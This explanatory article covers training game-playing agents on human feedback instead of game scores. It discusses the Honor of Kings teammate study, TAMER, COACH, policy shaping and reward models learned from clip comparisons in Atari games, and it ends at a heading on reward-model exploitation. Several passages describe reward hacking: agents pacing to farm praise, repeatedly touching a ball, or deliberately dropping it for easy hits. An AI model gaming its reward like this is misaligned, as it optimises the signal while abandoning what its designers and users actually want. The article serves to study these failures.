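# Training game agents on human feedback instead of game scores, and what players think of the result

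## Game scores, human feedback and what players judge

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses actions in a game. Developers commonly train such agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent receives a number for how it acts and, over many games, shifts towards actions that earn higher numbers. Usually code computes the number from game events such as points, wins or lap times, but some researchers instead base it on the judgments of people who watch the agent play. Players may find the resulting agent more natural, more useful or more fun to play with, but few researchers have tested this directly.

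An agent trained to win can be a frustrating teammate. In *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave each of 30 experienced players four teammates controlled by Wukong, an agent that its developers had trained to win and that plays at the level of the top 1% of players. In one match, a player went after a monster that yields a resource, but Wukong competed for it and the player got nothing. In another, Wukong ignored a player who was trying for a multiple kill, and the attempt failed. One participant wrote that these teammates "frequently left me feeling isolated and undervalued". The less skilled half of the group rated the experience 2.40 on a five-point scale where 3 meant about as good as human teammates.

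Wukong's training had worked as intended. Its reward gave 4 points for destroying the enemy base, 1 for a kill, and small amounts for gold, experience and attacking monsters. None of these depended on what a human teammate was trying to do. When Gao and colleagues asked the 30 players what they wanted from a match, a high personal performance score got more votes than victory.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

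An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that gives every available action a probability. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is one number. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onwards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

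G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The value of a situation, V(s), is the return that the agent would collect from there on average if it kept to its current policy. Q(s, a) is the same average for an agent that first takes action a and only then goes back to its policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the advantage of an action as the difference between the two:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

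An action has a positive advantage if it does better than the agent's current policy would on average. The advantage is always zero when averaged over the policy's own choices. Many training methods make actions with positive advantage more likely and other actions less likely. They could use raw returns instead, but those vary a lot from game to game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the advantage as a standard way to get a steadier signal.

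In a navigation task from Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an agent has to get round two walls to reach a goal. Suppose it loses 1 point per second, with no discounting, and at the first corner its policy is equally likely to cut close along the wall, which takes 15 seconds, or go through the middle, which takes 19. The two returns are −15 and −19, so the value of standing at the corner is −17. Cutting close therefore has an advantage of +2 and the middle route −2, so training will push the agent towards the wall. The agents at Microsoft Research did learn to bump and drag along it, which looks jarring to a viewer but carries no points penalty.

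### Where the number comes from

Suppose a designer compares clips of the agent's movement and prefers those where it stays away from the walls. A reward model, which is a network or formula fitted to human judgements, adds 6 points in total to the middle route and none to the other.

| Route | Return, time only | Advantage, time only | Return with learned reward | Advantage with learned reward |
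|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall (15 s) | −15 | +2 | −15 | −1 |
| Through the middle (19 s) | −19 | −2 | −13 | +1 |

The signs flip, and training now favours the middle route. The learning procedure is the same in both cases. It takes in one number per step, regardless of where that number came from.

An agent trained through a reward model still receives a single number, though the human judgement behind it may well be richer than a game score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward function as a fixed part of the environment, while the newer method replaces it with a learned model of human preferences. This gives the designer more flexibility but adds complexity.

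A learned reward differs from a game score in where the number comes from and what it means. A time reward of −15 means fifteen seconds, which anyone can check against a clock, but the 6 points from the reward model have no unit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a learned reward of this kind stands for whatever aspects the judges were using, on the examples they saw, and fitting one does not require believing that human values are literally a single number. If the labellers (the people who judge recorded play to produce training data) attended to smooth movement, the number reflects smooth movement, but a player who later shares a match with the agent may care about something else.

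People disagree about whether one number can express everything they want from an agent. Murphy discusses the "reward hypothesis", the claim that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal, and notes that its truth depends on what "goals" and "purposes" mean. Basing the reward on human feedback also does not prevent the familiar failures of reward design. Murphy gives the example of a football agent that earns points for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. Similarly, when the style reward was weighted too heavily, the navigation agent moved to the point farthest from the walls and stayed away from the goal.

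### Marks, comparisons and requests

Agents receive human input in three main forms. One is the evaluative mark, a "good" or "bad" signal that a person attaches to a moment of play while watching the agent. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare this person to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but whose comments still help. Much of the appeal is that a person who could never demonstrate expert play may still recognise bad play.

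A pairwise preference is a person's choice of the better of two clips of play. Choosing is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single clip, and a reward model can then learn to give the chosen clips higher scores. In Microsoft Research's small navigation task, 50 choices were enough to move the agent off the walls.

Unlike marks and comparisons, a style request comes after training, as an instruction during play about how to carry out a task. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, liken it to an adverb modifying a verb, because the task stays fixed while the user chooses the manner. Their *Gran Turismo* driver can give up some pace to spare its tyres. Engineers wrote the reward for each style in code, so the user steers behaviour the agent has already learned and supplies no training data. Style requests therefore resemble coaching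 only from the player's side and are not coaching-style feedback in the strict sense, as marks and comparisons are.

### Natural, effective, enjoyable

"Better to play with" can mean at least three things. Players may find an agent natural, because it behaves as a person might. They may find it effective, because it plays skilfully or helps them. Or they may enjoy the game more with it. Together these make up an agent's perceived quality. All three are reports by people, so even perceived effectiveness can differ from the win rate.

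*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually clear example of players' ratings differing from match results. The researchers, at the games company Electronic Arts, built a two-against-two contest for control of a zone and compared three kinds of bot. The first followed hand-written rules. The second, the score-trained bots, learned the whole task from a reward for combat, movement, capturing the zone and survival. In the third, a language model chose from moment to moment among four skills, each trained separately by reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 games per pairing, the rule-based bots beat the score-trained bots 72.2% of the time and finished slightly ahead of the language-model team, 51.5% to 46.4%, a gap that could be chance. Yet the 15 people who played against all three rated the rule-based bots lowest on every question: challenge,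 skill, coordination, enjoyment and human-likeness.

The score-trained bots, by contrast, won 1.1% of their games against people, yet 5 of the 15 players picked them as the most human-like, compared with 1 for the rule-based bots and 9 for the language-model team. They also tied for the highest challenge rating, even though they almost never won. Their combat habits may explain this, since they fired often and killed about twice for every death but neglected the teamwork that wins the zone. The sample of 15 players is small, and none of the bots reached the neutral midpoint for human-likeness, so players were choosing among agents they generally found unconvincing.

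An agent can also play too well to seem natural. In shooting games, pixel-perfect aim shows that a player is a bot. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, point out that many bots become too weak to be believable without it. People also do things that serve no goal. They describe a *Diablo* player whose character leaves a trail of ice, which the player uses to draw shapes. An algorithm built to improve play would treat that as noise. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that agents can seem natural for different reasons, one because it moves smoothly and another because it is cautious about risk, and that these criteria can conflict.

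Enjoyment depends partly on things that no training signal can change. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, pooled 25 comparisons from nine studies of competitive games and found that responses on measures of motivation, emotion and arousal were about 0.63 standard deviations lower when players faced a computer opponent than when they faced a human one. Six of the studies deceived players about who or what they were facing, which isolates the effect of belief. But the five largest effects came from two studies with real human opponents, who may have played differently from the computer, so the pooled figure probably overstates the effect of the label "computer" alone. The label still seems likely to lower responses somewhat, and may do so even when an agent's behaviour improves.

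A high score and a good experience do not always conflict. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people each played with three AI partners and then ranked them. People scored 476 points on average with one partner, against 370 and 356 with the other two, and 48 of the 66 ranked that partner first. When people and agent share one goal and the score measures it well, a partner that raises the score is worth having, but Wukong's teammates had goals of their own.

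### The comparison that would answer the question

A study could test whether human feedback makes an agent better to play with by training two copies of the same agent in the same game for the same length of time, one on the game score and the other on people's judgements. Both copies would have the same network, reaction speed and access to information. People would then play with each copy without knowing which was which, and answer separate questions about how natural, effective and enjoyable they found it. The study would also record wins, to show whether any improvement in the players' experience came with fewer wins.

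The second half of the *Honor of Kings* experiment comes close to this design. Gao and colleagues trained Wukong further with an added reward for helping players reach the four personal goals that had drawn the most votes. They first estimated how well a player would do alongside the original agent, then rewarded the new one only for help beyond that baseline. Each of the 30 players tried both agents over 20 matches without being told which was on the team. The rating for gaming experience rose from 2.40 to 4.01 among the less skilled players and from 3.06 to 4.22 among the stronger ones. Win rates fell from 34% to 30% in the first group and from 52% to 46.7% in the second. If the matches split evenly between the agents, that is six and eight fewer wins in 150 games. Chance could explain differences that small, although a small drop also appeared in 10,000 simulated games.

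The ratings are hard to dismiss, but the new reward may not be the only cause. The retrained agent also had 40 more hours of training and an extra module that takes the player's recent behaviour as input, and players never tried a version of Wukong with these additions and the old reward. The instructions also told all players that their teammates would help with their individual goals, but only the retrained agent had been trained to do so. Players voted on the goals, and engineers turned them into points for kills, assists and captured resources, which were counted by code, so the agent was not trained on coaching-style feedback. The experiment supports the view that a reward built around what players want can produce an agent they rate higher than one trained to win. It does not show whether marks or comparisons from people watching the agent would work as well.

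Tests of this kind are rare partly because the field has better tools for measuring how well agents play. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a broad survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), finds stronger shared benchmarks for play within a well-defined game than for human experience. A researcher can rank two agents by score overnight, but Gao and colleagues needed 600 matches of 10 to 20 minutes each, with paid players, to rank agents by experience.

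## Learning from praise and criticism given during play

People usually give praise or criticism by pressing buttons, which the computer records as +1 or −1, with no press counting as 0. This feedback is easy to collect, but its meaning is less obvious. It might be a reward that the agent adds up like points, a rating of an action's long-term worth, evidence that the action was right or wrong, or a comparison of the action with the agent's recent play. Researchers have built learning methods on each of these interpretations, and the same button presses can train different behaviour under each.

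### Why adding up praise goes wrong

Marks for praise and criticism can replace the game score as the reward, so no new learning method is needed. In 2011, Pilarski and colleagues trained the controller of a prosthetic arm this way, using marks of +0.5 and −0.5. According to Zhang and colleagues, the controller learned useful behaviour from consistent marks but did worse with inconsistent ones.

Even consistent feedback can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent has to walk four steps down a corridor to a door, where the episode ends. The trainer gives +1 for each step towards the door and nothing for each step back. Walking straight to the door earns 4 points, but pacing forward and back for 20 steps earns 10 without ever reaching it. Moderate discounting does not help. With γ = 0.9, the direct walk is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, while endless pacing is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) =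 5.26.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, call such loops positive reward cycles. A trainer whose marks count as reward has to check them for loopholes, as an engineer checks a score. In the corridor, the trainer could stop the pacing by criticising each backward step as strongly as they praise a forward one. But people's marks tend to favour praise, as Poole and Lee (2021) report in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, so the agent can still find loops.

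### TAMER: a mark as the value of an action

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which avoids these loops by never adding marks together. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already thought ahead. Someone who praises a well-placed Tetris piece has presumably considered the pieces still to come, so the mark covers the move's long-term consequences. In the terms of Zhang and colleagues, the mark H(s, a) is roughly Q(s, a) for the policy the trainer has in mind.

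The computer fits a model, Ĥ, that predicts the mark for any action in any situation. It does so by making the squared errors as small as possible over all the marks so far:

Σ [Ĥ(s, a) − H(s, a)]²

The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted mark. In the corridor, the model predicts +1 for a forward step and 0 for a backward one, so the agent walks to the door. This is the same as setting γ to 0, because later marks don't affect the choice.

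Feedback also arrives late, and in a fast game an agent may have acted several times before the trainer responds. TAMER therefore divides each piece of praise or criticism among recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to mean each one. The assumed delay matters considerably. Poole and Lee report that in tests of a later neural-network version, spreading the credit evenly over actions from 0.28 to 4 seconds earlier worked well, while a different delay curve did much worse.

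An agent that ignores future marks copes poorly with situations it has not met. A variant called VI-TAMER went back to adding up predicted marks. According to Poole and Lee, it handled a rearranged grid better but also began to exploit the praise. The remedy was to let the task continue after the goal, so that reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise. If the agent in the corridor returns to the start each time it reaches the door, 20 steps of walking earn 20 points, while 20 steps of pacing still earn 10.

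### Policy shaping: a mark as evidence

Policy shaping treats "good" and "bad" as fallible testimony about whether an action was right. Let Δ be the number of times the trainer has called an action right minus the number of times they have called it wrong, and let C be the probability that any one mark is correct. The probability that the action is a good one is then

P(good) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

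If a trainer is right 80% of the time, one "right" gives a probability of 0.80 that the action is right, two more "right" marks than "wrong" ones give 0.94, and one "wrong" gives 0.20. A trainer who guesses at random has C = 0.5, and the formula then gives 0.5 regardless of the number of marks. Further praise only makes the computer more certain, so it can't collect points by repeating a loop of praised actions.

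The method can combine this evidence with what the agent has learned from the game score. Suppose that, from the score alone, the agent would jump 30% of the time and wait 70%. The trainer has called jumping right twice and waiting wrong once, which gives jumping a weight of 0.94 and waiting a weight of 0.20. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 0.94 = 0.28 for jumping and 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14 for waiting, so the agent now jumps two times in three.

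Zhang and colleagues group policy shaping with the methods that treat feedback as reward. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead describes the feedback as labels on the policy, which fits the formula better. Like TAMER, policy shaping assumes that an action deserves the same feedback no matter how the agent has been playing.

### The virtual-dog experiment

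MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After every step, the person moved a slider whose labels ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers coded each answer as a number from −50 to 50.

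The researchers had scripted the dog's three walks, so it was not learning. On the first two, a "bad" dog went straight through the green, an "alright" dog took a detour around it, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. On the third walk every dog took the detour, so all participants saw the same first step from the same square. Their marks for that step depended on what the dog had done before.

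| Dog's behaviour on the first two walks | Mean mark | Median mark |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a dog perform badly tended to praise the detour, while the others tended to criticise it. Giving each action a fixed score cannot reproduce this pattern. The pattern also causes trouble for policy shaping, because if a trainer praises the detour early on and criticises it once the agent has improved, the two judgements cancel and the formula returns to 0.5, as if the trainer had given no feedback.

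Only the "bad" group differed reliably from the other two, and the marks varied widely within each group. The researchers had also told participants in advance whether their dog was bad, alright or good, so the label, as well as the dog's behaviour, may have influenced the marks. Still, the direction of the main difference is familiar from ordinary teaching, where a beginner gets praise for a shot that would disappoint a professional's coach.

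### A mark as an advantage

The advantage of an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), changes in a similar way as an agent improves. Suppose an agent has one action left before the episode ends and can choose from three, worth 0, 5 and 10 points.

| What the agent currently does | Value of the situation | Advantage of the 0-point action | Advantage of the 5-point action | Advantage of the 10-point action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
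| Always picks the worst | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Picks each equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Always picks the best | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action always scores 5 points. Its advantage falls from +5 when the agent always picks the worst action to −5 when the agent always picks the best. A trainer who based feedback on the advantage would therefore praise this action at first and criticise it later.

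MacGlashan and colleagues identify three teaching habits that fit this pattern. One is diminishing feedback, where praise for a good action fades as the agent adopts it: the best action's advantage falls from +10 to +5 to 0. Another is differential feedback, where a bigger improvement earns a stronger mark, as when the agent that always picks the worst action gets +10 for the best action but only +5 for the middle one. The third is shaping feedback, in which the trainer praises a step that is merely better than before and criticises it once the agent can do better still. (The researchers call this habit "policy shaping" too, but it has nothing to do with the method of that name.)

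The dog experiment supports the claim that people judge an action partly against the agent's recent play, but it does not show that their marks equal the advantage. If they did, a dog that always takes the detour would get a mark of about 0 for taking it again, because it is doing no better or worse than usual. People gave it −18.3 on average. The detour should also have drawn the harshest marks after good behaviour, and it did not, though the gap between those two groups could be due to chance. Perhaps people also mark an agent down for failing to improve.

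### How COACH turns a mark into learning

Many reinforcement-learning systems pair the policy with a critic, a second component that estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. MacGlashan and colleagues removed the critic and let the person do its job. They called the result COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In its simplest form, a mark f changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, as follows:

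θ ← θ + α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability the policy gives the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. The step size α controls how far θ moves. A positive mark moves θ in that direction, a negative mark moves it the opposite way, and θ stays the same if there is no mark. Dividing by π(s, a) keeps common actions from being favored just because the agent tries them more often and so gets more marks for them.

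For example, an agent might be equally likely to turn left or right, with one adjustable preference for each and α = 0.2. If it turns left and the trainer gives +1, the chance of turning left rises from 50% to about 55%. A mark of +4 would raise it to 69%, and −1 would lower it to 45%.

In real time, the computer also has to work out which action the trainer meant. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. COACH handles this with a fixed delay and an eligibility trace, which is a fading record of the agent's recent choices. At each moment:

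1. The agent picks an action from its policy, and the computer adds up any marks that have just arrived.
2. The computer looks back a fixed number of steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time, and finds the action the agent took then.
3. It multiplies the old trace by a number λ between 0 and 1, so that earlier actions fade, and adds the direction that would make the action from step 2 more likely.
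4. It multiplies the trace by the mark and by α, and adds the result to θ.

One mark can therefore strengthen or weaken a run of actions. MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set the delay to six steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and used two traces. For marks of +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action kept about 21% of its weight after one second. For marks of +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action kept about 83% of its weight after one minute.

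The long trace let the trainer reward a whole routine. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a pink ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and gave +4 when it arrived. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball to guide it. It learned this and four other behaviours in under two minutes each, although the trainer was one of the researchers and knew exactly how COACH worked.

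MacGlashan and colleagues trained the same robot with TAMER, which learned the simpler behaviours but tended to forget them. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball by giving many quick rewards, which added up to a large number, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it a single reward. The robot promptly drove forward, because TAMER had treated the small reward as a new, lower rating for staying still, which now fell below the rating for moving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely, so a trainer can praise less over time without undoing earlier lessons.

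### What happens when trainers mark differently

If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH is mathematically guaranteed to settle at a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. To give exact advantages, though, a trainer would have to see inside the agent and know how likely it was to take each action. In practice, people estimate this by watching the agent. The optimum is also defined by the trainer's judgements, so the agent may not end up with the highest game score.

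*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examined three ways a trainer might score an agent's actions. The trainer could give only the action's immediate reward, give 1 for the intended action and 0 for any other, or give the exact advantage. The researchers simulated these trainers in a 10-by-10 grid and ran each learning method ten times.

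TAMER did badly when feedback was based on immediate rewards, as its design would suggest, because it relies on the trainer to account for the future. It also struggled with feedback based on advantages, but Shah and colleagues point to other experiments in which it handled this well, so that result is unsettled. They also cite behavioural evidence that people do not usually base their feedback on immediate reward, so TAMER's clearest failure may be uncommon with human trainers.

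COACH ignores the discount factor, so it can favour the wrong action. Suppose going left earns 4 points now and 10 on the next step, while going right earns 10 now and nothing later. With γ below 0.6, right is the better choice, but COACH still favours left. Shah and colleagues corrected this with E-COACH, which gives less weight to updates later in an episode, and proved that it converges under all three kinds of feedback.

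In the same grid, Q-learning, a standard method that adds up rewards, also did well with all three simulated trainers. So adding up marks can work if the trainer is perfectly consistent. The argument for marks of 1 and 0 assumes that an agent doing the right thing keeps earning 1 forever, so it does not cover the corridor, where the praise stops at the door.

Human trainers vary more than simulated ones. Zhang and colleagues describe research by Loftin and colleagues in which some people mostly rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, some mostly punished, and some hardly responded. Their approach depended partly on their experience of training pets. Silence probably means "wrong" when it comes from someone who mostly rewards and "fine" when it comes from someone who mostly punishes. In a study with *Pac-Man*, Cederborg and colleagues changed what silence meant by changing the instructions.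 The agent learned well only if its method interpreted silence accordingly.

It is also very hard for a trainer to give feedback with buttons while playing. Some researchers have tried to read approval from facial expressions or gestures instead. Poole and Lee review work on brain signals, including a response that appears within about half a second of seeing a mistake. Sensors on the scalp can detect this response without any deliberate action, but detection is unreliable, and it is still unclear whether a missing signal means approval or nothing at all.

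### Tests in games

Knox and Stone ran an early test of TAMER in *Tetris*, with trainers who included people outside computer science. They wanted a method that anyone who knew the task could use, even without programming skill. Their instructions allowed trainers about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real training. By its third game, a TAMER agent was clearing more than 50 lines. A conventional reinforcement-learning method had learned almost nothing by that point, but after about 1,500 games it was clearing more than 3,000 lines. Poole and Lee report that in other simple tasks, too, TAMER learned quickly at first but finished behind an agent trained on the ordinary reward.

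The original TAMER used a simple model that could not handle raw screen images. *Deep TAMER* (2017) replaced it with a neural network. The network first learned to compress and reconstruct game images, so it could pick out useful features before receiving any feedback. The system then reused earlier feedback many times. Nine people trained agents to play *Bowling* on the Atari, an early home console. After 15 minutes, most of the agents outscored their trainers.

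This is good evidence that a trainer does not need to play well to teach an agent to play well. The agents also outscored others trained by conventional deep reinforcement learning, in one of the few tests to compare human feedback with a game score as the training signal. The test compared bowling scores, not whether anyone found one agent's play more natural or more pleasant to watch.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, gave COACH a neural network and tested it in *Minecraft*, a game set in a world of blocks. This version, Deep COACH, learned directly from screen images. Each time the trainer gave praise or criticism, the computer stored up to ten of the steps leading up to it and replayed them later. For the trainer's benefit, the researchers made the agent always take its most likely action, because random actions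 would have been confusing to judge. They also kept the probabilities of different actions close together, so that a few pieces of feedback visibly changed the agent's behaviour.

The agent had to find a gold block in the middle of a room in one task and walk clockwise around the edge in the other. Two of the authors acted as trainers and slowed the game to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react. Deep COACH learned both tasks with fewer than 100 marks over 10 to 15 minutes. Deep TAMER found the gold block about as reliably, but it stopped often while walking around the room and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Trainers gave mostly negative marks early on, and fewer marks of any kind as Deep COACH improved. Diminishing feedback would explain the decline, although trainers also give fewer marks when they are tired.

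Walking laps is a useful test because a simple score captures it poorly. If the agent earned points at each corner and lost them for crossing the middle, Arumugam and colleagues argue, it would learn to stand in one corner and keep collecting points. An engineer could prevent that by making the reward depend on which corner the agent visited last. The trainers did not need such a rule because they could criticise the agent when it stopped. However, the researchers did not train an agent on the flawed score to check that it would stay in one corner. They reported results for reward, distance and angle, and left the experience of ordinary trainers, including how satisfied they were, to future work.

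More recent studies have involved more people. *GUIDE* (2024) recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the tasks or the learning methods. They gave live feedback for 10 minutes in each of three games: *Bowling*, a treasure hunt and a game of hide-and-seek. They could give any value from −1 to 1, instead of just pressing "good" or "bad". *GUIDE* returned to treating feedback as reward, but added it to the reward for finishing the task. It also trained a model to predict the person's feedback, and the agent learned from those predictions for another 10 minutes after the person had left. The researchers then tested the agents in conditions that had not appeared in training.

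In the instructions published with *CREW* (2024), a platform for such experiments, the trainer's goal in the same three games is to guide the agent to the highest bowling score, to the treasure "as quickly as possible" and to a quick capture of the hider. Those 50 people could in principle have rewarded an agent for moving gracefully or for giving the hider a sporting chance, but feedback given under these instructions largely follows the game score. It may help an agent learn faster, though it gives little reason to expect play that people would enjoy more.

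*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) continues this work on live feedback, and keeps using a learned reward model after the human trainer leaves. It learns from preferences rather than the raw feedback values GUIDE used, because people's standards shift during training. A person may praise a clumsy move in the first minute and criticise it in the ninth. A model that averages the two ratings will be wrong about one of them, and the trainer can't correct it after leaving.

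## Learning a reward from comparisons of gameplay clips

A person who compares two clips side by side applies the same standard to both, so it matters less if that standard shifts during training. Comparisons also reduce how much play people have to judge. An agent learning an Atari game from the screen may practise for 50 million steps, or over 900 hours at normal speed, which is too much for people to score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to judge less than 1% of the play and trained a reward model on their choices. The model then supplied the reward for all of the play.

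### The training loop

The policy and the reward model are separate neural networks, and both start out untrained. Training repeats five steps:

1. The agent plays, and the computer records it.
2. The computer cuts pairs of clips from the recordings, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a labeller.
3. The labeller picks the better clip, or answers "tie" or "can't tell". The computer throws away the pairs that nobody could judge.
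4. The computer adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, and the agent plays again.

The steps run in parallel, so the agent keeps practising while labellers work through its earlier clips. In the Atari experiments, the first 500 pairs of clips came from an agent pressing buttons at random, and the rate of labelling fell during training. The labellers were contractors, who typically took 3 to 5 seconds per choice. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 choices would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

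Clip length is a compromise. Labellers needed some time to work out what was happening, so very short clips wasted effort. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per second of viewing. The researchers chose the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length, which was 1.7 seconds for Atari. The two clips usually start from different situations, but labellers can also compare moments within one episode.

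### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives every step of play a number. Adding these up over a clip gives the clip's predicted return, R. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, turns two predicted returns into the probability that a labeller will prefer the first clip:

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the predicted returns for two clips are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e² / (e² + e¹) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

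The computer then compares the prediction with the actual choice, using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(first) + μ₂ ln P(second)]

Here μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0 if the labeller chose the first clip, μ₁ is 0 and μ₂ is 1 if they chose the second, and both are 0.5 for a tie. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to minimise the total loss. A choice the model gave a low probability therefore changes it more than a likely one, and a tie moves the two clips' returns closer together.

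Only the gap between the returns affects the prediction. Returns of 102 and 101 also give 73%, so a learned reward has no natural zero, and the researchers had to rescale it before training the policy. Comparisons also give little information about how much better one clip is than the other. If one clip earns 10 points and the other earns more, the labeller picks the second clip whether it earned 11 or 100.

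People sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a labeller answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the 73% to 71% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Without that limit, one mistaken label could produce a very large loss if the model's prediction was close to 0% or 100%.

### Atari: people's choices against the score

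Christiano and colleagues tested the method on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices per game. They blacked out the score so that the computer could not read it. They also ran versions in which a program made the choices, always picking the clip that had earned more points. These score-generated labels show how the method performs when the choices contain no mistakes.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine games. They first trained each agent to copy recordings of an expert player, then improved it with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. At their estimate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 would take about nine hours.

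The table's 2017 column compares agents trained on comparisons with agents trained on the score. The comparison labels were generated from the score, except where people are mentioned. The last column gives average game scores from 2018, first for agents trained on a reward learned from score-generated labels, then for agents trained on the score itself.

| Game | 2017: comparisons against the score | 2018: people's labels against score-generated ones | 2018: points with learned reward / with score |
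|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | Level or close | Better | 4,100 / 5,170 |
| Breakout | Behind | Clearly worse | 85 / 310 |
| Enduro | Ahead, with people's labels | Similar | 1,200 / 1,930 |
| Hero | Not tested | Similar | 35,000 / 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Not tested | Clearly worse | 3,000 / 4,640 |
| Pong | Level or close | Clearly worse | 19 / 11 |
| Private Eye | Not tested | Similar | 52,000 / 42,500 |
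| Q*bert | Close in the end; with people's labels, stuck on the first level | Similar | 14,000 / 21,800 |
| Seaquest | Close in the end, but slower | Similar | 500 / 12,400 |
| Space Invaders | Behind | Not tested | Not tested |

In 2017, agents trained on people's labels did about as well as those trained on score-generated labels in most games, or slightly worse. They often matched agents trained on 40% fewer score-generated labels. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

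Human feedback beat the game score most clearly in Enduro, a driving game. The score rewards overtaking, but an agent that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Labellers preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car, so it could learn from partial progress. That comparison used one particular learning method, though, and Christiano and colleagues note that another method, trained on the ordinary score, had reached about the same level as the agent trained on human feedback.

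The same habit of rewarding steps in the right direction did harm elsewhere. Ibarz and colleagues found that labellers in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agents sometimes let the ball drop on purpose, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game with many ways to die, labellers marked down clips that showed a death. The game's score doesn't penalise deaths, and the agent became passive. Labellers also favoured clips where an agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This trapped some agents in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where they repeated the same useless moves.

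Labelling mistakes also explain some of the gap. Labellers chose the wrong clip 5% to 10% of the time. When the researchers added errors at that rate to score-generated labels, performance barely fell in most games, but it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge. Points are so rare in that game that few pairs of clips carry any information, and the reward model can't learn well without them.

These comparisons all measure success by the game's score. An agent that avoids dying in Montezuma's Revenge counts as a failure because it earns few points, even though it did what the labellers seem to have wanted. Nobody asked the labellers, or anyone else, whether they liked how the finished agents played.

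As in the *GUIDE* study, the labellers' instructions tied their judgement closely to the score. Christiano and colleagues told them to play each game for five minutes and then choose the clip in which "better things happen". They also gave labellers a guide to what counted as better, such as knocking the ball past the opponent's paddle in Pong and passing as many cars as possible in Enduro. Labellers were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and judge only what they saw.

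In one small experiment, however, the researchers trained an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars without passing them or falling behind, which is the opposite of what the score rewards. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent stayed almost exactly level with other cars for much of the game, though changes in the scenery confused it. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the result from video. Still, comparisons can teach a way of playing that training on the score would not produce.

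### How agents exploit a reward model

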